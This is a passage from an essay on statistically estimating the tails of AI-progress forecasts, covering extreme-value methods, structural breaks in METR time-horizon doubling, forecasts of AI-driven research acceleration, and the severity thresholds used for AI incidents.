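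Assuming a shape for the distribution greatly reduces the number of observations needed. If the data are normal, 26 observations are enough to set an upper limit on the 95th percentile, at about 2.3 sample standard deviations above the sample mean. PNNL's *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits*, guidance from a US national laboratory, recommends such limits when the analyst is confident that the data are normal. Nobody has grounds for such confidence about AI progress, and if the assumption is wrong, the stated 95% is wrong too.

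### Fitting a curve to the largest observations

Extreme-value methods make a weaker assumption, which concerns only the far end of the distribution. The most widely used one is called peaks over threshold:

1. Choose a high threshold t and note the share s of observations above it.
2. Subtract t from each of those observations to get its excess.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. In this distribution, the probability that an excess is larger than z is (1 + γz/σ)^(−1/γ), where σ sets the scale and γ is the tail index.
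4. Calculate any quantile above the threshold as t + (σ/γ) × [((1 − τ)/s)^(−γ) − 1].

The generalised Pareto distribution is used for tails for much the same reason that the normal distribution is used for averages. For a wide range of distributions, excesses over a threshold approach the generalised Pareto shape as the threshold rises, regardless of the rest of the distribution. A positive shape parameter γ gives a power-law tail, and a γ of zero gives an exponential one. If γ is negative, the tail stops at a maximum, as scores on a capped benchmark do.

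Suppose that 20 out of 400 observations are above a threshold of 100, and that the fit gives σ = 50 and γ = 0.5. The 99th percentile is then 224 and the 99.9th is 707. 400 observations are too few to estimate the second figure directly, since on average only 0.4 of them would exceed it. The method's main attraction is that it can extrapolate this far. The extrapolation depends on the threshold being high enough for the theory to apply, and on the same curve continuing past the last observation, which the data can't confirm.

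The extrapolation is also very sensitive to γ. According to a formula in Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, the standard error of γ for independent data is (1 + γ)/√k, where k is the number of observations above the threshold. With 20 of them, that is 0.34. If γ were one standard error lower or higher and σ stayed at 50, the 99th percentile would be 192 or 270, and the 99.9th would be 375 or 1,610. (Errors in σ tend to offset errors in γ, so the true range is somewhat narrower.)

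### The Hill estimator

An analyst who assumes a power law can estimate γ more precisely. The Hill estimator divides each of the k largest observations by the (k+1)th largest and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. Its standard error is γ/√k, which is a third of the previous figure when γ is 0.5.

If the ten values in forecast A were ten observations, the top five would be 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times the sixth-largest, which is 20 hours. The tail estimate is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, 0.81, with a standard error of 0.36. In B the last ratio is 50 instead of 5, which raises the estimate to 1.27, with a standard error of 0.57. Changing one observation therefore moves the estimate from a tail with a finite mean to a tail without one, though neither estimate rules out the other case.

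If the true γ is 0.5, an analyst needs about 96 tail observations to get a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.1. If the tail is the top tenth of the data, that requires about 960 observations in total.

A small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large one brings in observations from the middle of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. Chernozhukov and his co-authors suggest using at least 30. In their example, they used the worst 5% of 1,738 daily returns on Citigroup shares from 2009 to 2015. After correcting for bias, they estimated γ at 0.35, with a 90% interval from 0.25 to 0.46. Even with seven years of daily data, that interval puts the ratio of expected shortfall to the quantile between 1.33 and 1.86.

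In a small sample, the theory may describe only a handful of the largest values. *Fixed-k Asymptotic Inference About Tail Properties* develops confidence intervals for this situation. *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data* (2020) explains that if the number of usable tail observations stays fixed, no estimate of γ converges on the true value, however much other data the analyst collects. Valid intervals are still possible, but they will be wide. For AI, a hundred more ordinary model releases would therefore help much less than a few more exceptional ones.

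### Adding predictors

A regression needs even more data, because the extreme observations have to determine several coefficients at once. Chernozhukov's *Extremal quantile regression* works out how quantile regression behaves in the far tail. The hypothetical AI regression scored 0.4 on the rule of thumb used in the later overview, and the recommended minimum is 15 to 20. Below a score of about 1, the estimated line itself can be very inaccurate.

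For such cases, the overview recommends estimating less extreme quantiles and extrapolating from them. Rewritten for the upper tail, one version of the formula for the 99th percentile is

q(0.99) = q(0.9) + [(10^γ − 1) / (1 − 2^(−γ))] × [q(0.9) − q(0.8)].

If the 80th percentile is 40 hours and the 90th is 60, the formula gives a 99th percentile of 158 hours if γ is 0.25, 208 if it is 0.5 and 309 if it is 0.8. The formula replaces the missing extreme observations with an assumption about γ, so it helps only if γ is known reasonably well.

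The two approaches can give very different estimates, as they did on the Citigroup data. The regression had seven coefficients, and about nine days fell in the worst 0.5%, which gives a score of 1.2. Direct estimation gave a coefficient of −2.2 for the effect of the previous day's fall in the share price, while extrapolation gave −4.8.

The theory also assumes that extreme events don't cluster, so one crash isn't usually followed immediately by another. In AI, several companies can release exceptional models within a few months because of the same new training method. Counting these models as independent extremes would overstate the evidence.

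### Which summary suffers most

Expected shortfall and expectiles use the size of extreme observations, so their estimates are more exposed to a few large values. Let k be the expected number of observations beyond the τ-quantile. For a power-law tail at a high level, the standard errors, as shares of the quantity being estimated, are roughly:

quantile: γ / √k

expected shortfall: γ × √[2(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)] / √k

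expectile: γ × √[2γ/(1 − 2γ)] / √k.

The expectile formula comes from a theorem by Daouia and colleagues. With k at 25, the three formulas give:

| γ | Quantile | Expected shortfall | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.45 | 9% | 30% | 27% |

The expectile has the smallest error when the tail is light, partly because it is then a less extreme point than the quantile at the same level. It loses this advantage when γ exceeds 0.25. As γ approaches 0.5, the errors of the expectile and expected shortfall grow without limit, while the quantile's error hardly changes.

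An expectile requires only a finite mean, but the theorem about its standard error requires a finite variance, which means γ below 0.5. The same applies to expected shortfall when the analyst estimates it by averaging the largest observations. A quantile requires neither a finite mean nor a finite variance.

For heavier tails, an analyst can estimate γ first and multiply the quantile by the appropriate factor, such as 1/(1 − γ) for expected shortfall. But when γ is close to 1, this factor is very sensitive to errors in γ. If the true γ is 0.8, the factor should be 5. With 25 tail observations, the Hill estimator's standard error is 0.16, so an estimate one standard error too high would be 0.96, which gives a factor of 25.

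Daouia and colleagues found something similar in simulations when they estimated the 0.995 expectile from 100 observations of a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which γ is one third. The typical error (the root mean square) was 150% of the true value when they extrapolated from a less extreme expectile. It was about 4,800% when they calculated the expectile from a quantile and an estimated γ, probably because that formula grows without limit as the estimated γ approaches 1. With 1,000 observations and a more extreme level, the errors were 48% and 54%. These figures all use the best choice of k for each method, which an analyst with real data wouldn't know.

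### How accurate the newest methods are

Two papers from 2025 improve on the standard methods, and both work with far more data than AI forecasters have. Carl and colleagues address dependence between successive observations. They simulated 5,000 series for each of several processes and tried to estimate the level that one observation in n exceeds. In one process, each value kept 80% of the previous value and added a very heavy-tailed shock. The table shows how often three kinds of interval contained the true level:

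| Observations (number above the threshold) | Bayesian, ignoring dependence | Bayesian, adjusted for dependence | Conventional, adjusted for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (25) | 42% | 77% | 41% |
| 4,000 (400) | 45% | 92% | 72% |

The intervals that ignored dependence barely improved with more data. In another process with independent, less heavy-tailed shocks, the same kind of interval contained the true value 93% of the time with 1,000 observations. Ignoring dependence could therefore do more harm than a badly chosen threshold for AI, where successive models resemble each other. Even the smallest sample in these experiments was almost 40 times as large as the sample of 26 AIs.

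Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, found an inconsistency in the method of *Vulnerable Growth*. If linear quantile regressions hold throughout the tail and are combined with a skewed t-distribution, γ must be the same in all conditions. Far enough into the tail, the expected longrise is then a fixed multiple of the quantile, so calculating it adds no information. Their alternative lets γ vary with the predictors and estimates it from the most extreme observations.

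On simulated data resembling US growth, with 250, 500 and 750 observations, the older method substantially underestimated the expected longrise, while the new one had almost no bias for forecasts one quarter ahead. The simulations favoured the new method because γ varied in them, but the new method also did better when γ was constant.

The paper then forecasts US growth a year ahead for 488 quarters, from 1895 to 2016. About 49 outcomes should have fallen outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The older method had 27 outside and the new one 48. If the quarters were independent, 27 would be 3.3 standard deviations below the expected number, which is strong evidence that the older method's range was too wide. But forecasts a year ahead overlap, and 488 quarters contain only 122 separate years. With 122 independent outcomes, the same proportional shortfall would be 1.6 standard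 deviations, which could plausibly be chance even with more than a century of data.

### Testing a stated percentile

AI forecasters have much shorter records. Suppose a panel has published a 95th percentile for each of 20 independent questions. If the percentiles are correct, the chance that no outcome exceeds them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they are really 90th percentiles, the chance is still 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Seeing no exceedances is therefore only about three times as likely with an accurate panel as with one that understates the risk by half.

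A formal test does no better. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate panel below 5%, the analyst can reject only if at least four of the 20 outcomes exceed the panel's 95th percentiles. A panel whose 95th percentiles are really 90th percentiles would fail this test 13% of the time. Rejecting such a panel 80% of the time would take about 170 independent outcomes, or more than 42 years at one outcome per quarter.

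Less extreme percentiles are easier to check. If the panel's 90th percentiles are really 80th percentiles, a similar test on 20 outcomes detects the error 37% of the time. A panel could therefore use its 75th and 90th percentiles to test its general calibration. It could publish the 95th with a warning that nobody has checked it, because good results at the 75th percentile don't guarantee good results at the 95th.

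The test has even less power when the questions are related. If 20 benchmark scores tend to rise together, it may have only as much power as a test with five independent outcomes.

### Priors and pooling

One remedy for scarce data is a prior, which is a distribution for γ that the analyst chooses before looking at the observations. Suppose the prior is centred on 0.4, close to the Citigroup estimate, and carries as much weight as five tail observations. Combining it with the top five values from A and B gives:

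| | Hill estimate | Estimate with the prior | Expected shortfall as a multiple of the quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.27 | 0.83 | 6.0 |

Without the prior, the multiple would be about 5 for A and infinite for B. The new figures look more reasonable, but half of the information in them comes from the analyst's choice of prior, and a tail index from bank shares is weak evidence about AI. The prior may also have the most influence where it is least justified, because it rules out an infinite mean that the data leave open. Carl and colleagues show that the prior's influence disappears in large samples, but it remains with five tail observations, so an analyst should publish the result under at least two different priors.

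The other remedy is to pool data from many benchmarks and assume that they share one tail index. Pooling ten independent benchmarks would cut the standard error by a factor of about three. But the same models are tested on all ten, so the results are correlated. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten is only as informative as 1.8 independent ones.

The benchmarks may not share a tail index. Scores capped at 100% have a short tail, while time horizons have no upper limit, so a pooled γ could be wrong for both. Combining the benchmarks into a single measure first, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, reduces the error in each model's score, but it doesn't add any models. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is also harder to interpret than a time horizon.

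A broader form of pooling trains one forecasting model on many unrelated series. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such models that predict quantiles for series they weren't trained on, including electricity demand and prices. The models process each series in blocks of 32 time steps, so a record of 26 AIs wouldn't fill one block. Their tail predictions would be based almost entirely on other series, and an analyst would need some reason to think that AI progress behaves like those series.

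## Changes in the pace of AI progress and what they do to tail estimates

More observations reduce sampling error only if they all come from the same process. A series is non-stationary when its distribution changes over time. The time horizon is non-stationary because it grows, but if it grows steadily, an analyst can study doublings per month instead of hours and treat that rate as stable. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a switch to faster doubling, so it changes the growth rates too.

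Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for one year and every four months for the next. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of both years' results gives a doubling time of 5.1 months. Testing more models over those two years would bring the estimate closer to 5.1 months, which was not the true doubling time in either year.

The error is worst in the tail. Over the following 24 months, the fitted line predicts a 26-fold increase, but the increase will be 64-fold if the new pace continues. An analyst who assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling would give an increase of 64-fold or more only about a 0.5% chance.

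### From seven months to less than four

METR originally estimated in early 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 figure covers less than eight months, in which the time horizon doubled fewer than two times.

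Rounded time horizons from Understanding AI give a similar picture:

| Models compared | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (August 2025 to February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 3.0 months |

Each of these doubling times depends on just two measurements. On METR's older tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Using that figure would change the last two doubling times to 4.5 and 2.5 months, both still well below the 6.3 months of the earlier period.

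Epoch AI found that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. It also plots a path on which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026, but METR's November 2026 update still put it at about 3.6 months.

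### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published stronger evidence of a further change. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Because reasoning models appeared during that period, much of this speed-up would be on top of the one in 2024.

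The public estimates come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

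METR guesses that AI itself accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers advance faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

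The time horizon suggests a much smaller change. If progress had become twice as fast, the doubling time would have fallen from four months to about two, but METR's November figure is 3.6 months. The two measures cover different models and periods, so they could both be right.

### A jump or a faster trend

A one-off jump and a lasting increase in pace can look the same at first. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 30 in the past year. The pace may have doubled, or a single unusually good model may have added 15 points on top of the usual rise. The forecast for next year is a rise of 30 points in the first case and 15 in the second. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, it would grow 64-fold in the first case and eightfold in the second.

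In Anthropic's data, such a jump may have come with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new tier of larger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. He argues that the unreleased models METR included rule this out, and notes that including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

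The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) refitted METR's published points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump plus a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. The commenter thinks the pace may have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The error bars are wide enough that the apparent acceleration could also be noise.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

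Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently software uses it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the whole gain. If software used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.

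Software research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute),

with each quantity measured relative to its old trend. For software to improve two to three times as fast with experiment compute on trend, labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

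Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute would halve the required increase in labour productivity. Tadepalli also cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experiment compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

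Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of them rather than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a 1.3-fold increase in labour speed and an overall speed-up of about 1.1. These figures understate AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 is itself a capable model, and Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher.

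Faster progress on benchmarks may also affect everyday work less than the scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on real tasks inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. Forecasters of AI's economic effects therefore shouldn't assume that a break in benchmark scores means an equally large break in useful work.

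### A speed-up beyond the 96th percentile

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how a change of pace can affect a published tail. In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind its AI 2027 scenario. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. During 2026 its forecasts for the Automated Coder moved earlier again:

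| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Shorter estimates of the doubling time were a large part of the April revision. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write that Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

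In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their modelling and evidence had improved. They also found that three ways of estimating what an Automated Coder requires, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave similar dates. But all three methods feed into one model of how automation speeds up research, so comparing them couldn't reveal an error in that model.

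METR's report called that part of the model into question. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's numbers imply roughly that figure, since 80% of a 0.9 gain gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive used. A speed-up of 1.7 was therefore beyond the model's 96th percentile, and a report of the 90th or 95th percentile would have shown a lower figure.

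One such surprise doesn't prove that the distribution was wrong, and the size of the surprise depends on METR's estimate. If the overall acceleration were 1.4, the figure for all developers, and AI caused 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.3. The group still treats the result as a failure of its model. It has considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure as explanations, but calls its analysis highly preliminary and has reached no strong conclusion.

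Some of the relevant evidence existed in August but was private. Anthropic said publicly at the time that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor of two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A forecaster outside the company would have needed a wide upper tail to allow for this private evidence.

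One public warning had come in May, when METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The review also called the company's staff survey weak evidence, so it gave forecasters a reason to widen their tails but no number to use.

### Forecasting from the surviving simulations

Lifland and colleagues updated the forecast by keeping their old model and selecting only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required the AI-driven speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, because that meant the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the futures selected on the November figure alone.

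This method is a standard way to use new evidence, but it is less reliable when the model gave that evidence a low probability. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would reach a speed-up of 1.7. Those that do have unusual parameter values, and they may match METR's estimate for the wrong reason. For example, AI in these simulations usually already has the research judgement of a median human researcher. If the speed-up actually came from extra experiment compute, the simulations would match the present but still mispredict 2027.

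The group therefore also used simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of the simplest assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still predicts the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. The group's overall forecast is also 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

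### Two possible speeds

A forecast that allows for a break can be written as a choice between regimes, meaning periods with different but constant speeds. Over 24 months, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(24/7) = 10.8. A doubling time of four months multiplies it by 2⁶ = 64. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and compare forecasters who give the fast regime slightly different probabilities:

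| Chance of the fast regime | Mean | 90th percentile | 0.9 expectile | Average of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 15.6 | 10.8 | 35.8 | 58.7 |
| 11% | 16.6 | 64 | 38.8 | 64 |

The two forecasters almost agree, yet their 90th percentiles differ by a factor of six. The one who gives the fast regime a 9% probability reports a percentile that reflects only the slow regime. The other gives it 11% and reports a value from the fast regime, but readers can't tell from that value that this forecaster considers the slow regime eight times as likely. The percentile would be the same if the probability were 40% instead of 11%.

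The 0.9 expectile, which balances misses above and below it using unequal weights, changes by only 8%. Its value is about 36, an increase that neither regime can produce. A reader might plan for a 36-fold increase as a plausible fast outcome, when the fast outcome is 64-fold. The expectile also combines probability and speed, so different forecasts can give the same value. A 1.25% chance of a three-month doubling time, which gives a 256-fold increase, would produce the same 35.8 as a 9% chance of a 64-fold increase.

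The jump in the percentile comes partly from treating each regime's outcome as certain. If the number of doublings in each regime is instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7, the 90th percentile rises only from 30 to 37 as the chance of the fast regime goes from 9% to 11%. Forecasters should include this uncertainty within each regime, but they should still publish the regimes and their probabilities, because neither the 90th percentile nor the expectile shows that the forecast has two peaks.

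### Using only recent data

The obvious remedy for a break is to discard old observations. To see the cost, return to the example in which the doubling time falls from seven months to four halfway through a two-year period. Suppose a new leading model appears every two months and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, which roughly matches METR's factor of two in each direction. At the end of the two years, the typical results would be:

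| Data used | Models | Estimated doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 months | 4 | 4.0 months | 2.1 to 32 months |
| Last 12 months | 7 | 4.0 months | 2.9 to 6.4 months |
| Last 24 months | 13 | 5.1 months | 4.3 to 6.2 months |

The longest window has the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true current value of four months. The 12-month window is right on average but very imprecise. Extrapolated over the next two years, its interval runs from a 14-fold to a 300-fold increase. The analyst also doesn't know when the break happened, and choosing the window after seeing the data tends to exaggerate the change.

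Macroeconomists faced a similar problem in 2020. US GDP shrank at an annual rate of roughly 30% in the second quarter, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, and grew at a rate of roughly 35% in the third. Suppose a model is fitted to 172 ordinary quarters with average growth of 3% and a standard deviation of 3 points. Adding those two quarters leaves the average almost unchanged but raises the standard deviation to 4.6 points. If the model assumes a normal distribution, its 5th percentile falls from about −1.9% to about −4.5%, even though most later quarters were nothing like those two.

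Leaving out the two quarters restores the old estimates, but the model then assigns almost no probability to another such shock. A compromise is to keep the two quarters and let the size of the shocks increase temporarily, so that those quarters have little influence on the other estimates. The pandemic was an easier case than AI because everyone knew when it began and why, and growth soon returned to its usual range. Nobody knows whether the new pace of AI progress will last. Discarding all data from the seven-month period would also remove the evidence that progress can be that slow.

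### Weighting the regimes

An analyst can keep several regimes instead of choosing a window, and update their probabilities as results arrive. This uses old data without assuming that the old pace still holds, but it reacts slowly when measurements are noisy. Suppose the fast regime has 1.5 doublings per half-year, the slow regime has 0.86, and the fast regime starts with a probability of 10%. Growth over the next half-year then matches the fast regime exactly. With the same measurement error as before at the start and the end, this result is only 1.5 times as likely under the fast regime as under the slow one, so the fast regime's probability rises to 14%. After a full year of growth at the fast pace, it would be 37%.

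Direct evidence about causes can change forecasts faster than the trend itself. METR's visit to Anthropic changed forecasts within days because METR looked at why the pace had changed as well as whether it had. But evidence can only move weight between regimes that the analyst has thought of. If the analyst's fastest regime has a doubling time of seven months, no number of results will bring the estimate down to four months.

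### Intervals that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions about the process. To set a 90% upper limit, it adds to the forecast an amount that about 90% of past errors stayed below. This works for any forecasting method as long as past and future errors are interchangeable. Errors from before and after a break in the pace of progress are not.

An adaptive version changes the target after every outcome. If a is the miss rate used to set the current limit, the next one is

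new a = a + η × (0.1 − m),

where m is 1 if the outcome exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't, and η sets how quickly the method reacts. With η at 0.05, a miss lowers a from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. Each success raises a by half a percentage point, so it takes nine successes to undo one miss.

At these settings, the method guarantees that the share of misses over T forecasts will be within 19/T of 10%, whatever the data. That means within five percentage points after 380 forecasts, but within 95 after 20, which is too wide to be useful.

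Short records are also a problem, because with 12 past errors the method can't give a finite upper limit for a miss rate below 1/13, or 7.7%. A single miss would therefore make the next upper limit infinite. Adaptive intervals could work for quantities with daily or weekly outcomes, such as the volume of AI-enabled fraud at a bank. For half-yearly forecasts of capability, they would mostly switch between being too narrow and being infinite. They also widen only after a miss, when the fast progress has already happened.

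### Stress scenarios

When the data can't determine a regime's probability, planners can still ask what each regime would mean for them. Here are four paths for the time horizon over the next 24 months, starting from 40 hours:

| Scenario | Increase | Time horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No progress for a year, then doubling every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 130 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 10.8-fold | 430 hours |
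| Doubling every 3.6 months | 102-fold | 4,100 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months for a year, then every 1.8 months | 1,024-fold | 41,000 hours |

The last scenario ends with tasks that would take a person about 20 working years, but even that could be too mild. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

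A scenario exposes a plan's weak points without requiring a probability. Adding detail helps expose them but also makes the scenario less likely to come true exactly as described, a trade-off Lifland discusses in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Readers may mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast. A label such as "stress scenario, no probability assigned" would help prevent this, as would showing a slow path next to every fast one.

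Some critics would rely on such planning instead of forecasts. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes one of them, titotal, who recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and warns that precise yearly forecasts encourage overconfidence. The AI Futures Project replies that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The August forecast gives some support to both views. The model's 4% was probably too low, but because it was an explicit number, the group could see within three months that something was wrong.

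### Breaks towards slower progress

AI progress can also slow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. This moved their projection for the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which had been between late 2027 and mid-2029, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, before allowing for any speedup from AI doing research.

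The cost of running AI could become another limit. According to dprkay, the heaviest-spending tenth of OpenAI researchers each used at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's actual cost were a tenth of that, spending could double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable.

Companies or governments could also slow progress deliberately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and notes that agreeing to pace development, or pausing it, would delay its arrival. He argues that a plan should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

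The AI Futures forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown, but a planner can add one. If the chance of arrival by some date is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent arrival by then, the overall chance is 75% of 60%, or 45%.

A possible slowdown can also change the upper tail, depending on what would trigger it. In the example with two speeds, suppose the fast regime has a probability of 11%, and add a 20% chance that an agreement halts progress for the whole 24 months. If the agreement is equally likely under either regime, the fast regime's probability falls to 8.8%, and the 90th percentile drops from 64 to 10.8. If governments would act only when progress was otherwise slow, the fast regime would keep its 11% and the percentile would stay at 64. They seem more likely to act because progress was fast, which would lower the fast regime's probability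 further. A planner deciding whether such an agreement is needed should therefore use the forecast without it, since a tail that already assumes the agreement will make it look unnecessary.

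## The severity of AI incidents

A forecast of harm has to combine frequency, meaning how often incidents happen, with severity, meaning how much damage each one does. A thousand incidents that cost $1 million each and a single incident that costs $1 billion add up to the same yearly loss, but they call for different safeguards. If incidents arrive independently at an average of λ a year, and each has a probability s of passing some damage threshold, then

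P(at least one passes the threshold in a year) = 1 − e^(−λs).

With 200 incidents a year and s at 0.1%, this probability is 18%. *AI Incident Forecasting* extrapolates from a public database and predicts that incidents could increase six- to elevenfold within five years. If a sixfold increase left s unchanged, the probability would rise to 70%. If the extra incidents were all minor ones that nobody used to report, it would stay at 18%. A forecast of the number of incidents therefore doesn't show what will happen to the tail.

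Evaluators can test a new model's capabilities at any time, but they have to wait for incidents to happen, and the worst incidents may have no precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, finds that the most serious incidents appear to be getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. It adds that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could cause many losses at once. Most past incidents involved a single user or company, so they are a poor guide to such an event.

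### Deaths and dollars

Harm also has no common unit. Many definitions of a severe incident set one threshold for the number of people harmed and another for the money lost, and an incident qualifies if it passes either. If the two thresholds are meant to be equally bad, dividing the money threshold by the people threshold gives an implied value per person.

The table does this for several definitions. One comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, and another from SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. The rest come from forecasting questions by the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, and from a small play-money market titled *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*.

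| Definition | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Play-money market, one unit of harm | 1,000 deaths | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |
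| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The implied values differ by a factor of 20,000. Few of these authors probably meant to set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. But the mismatch affects which incidents count. An incident that killed 60 people and damaged little property would meet the thresholds in SB 53 and the Forecasting Research Institute's question, but would reach only the third of Saeri and colleagues' five levels. Forecasters can avoid this problem by treating deaths and dollar losses separately.

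### What incident collections record

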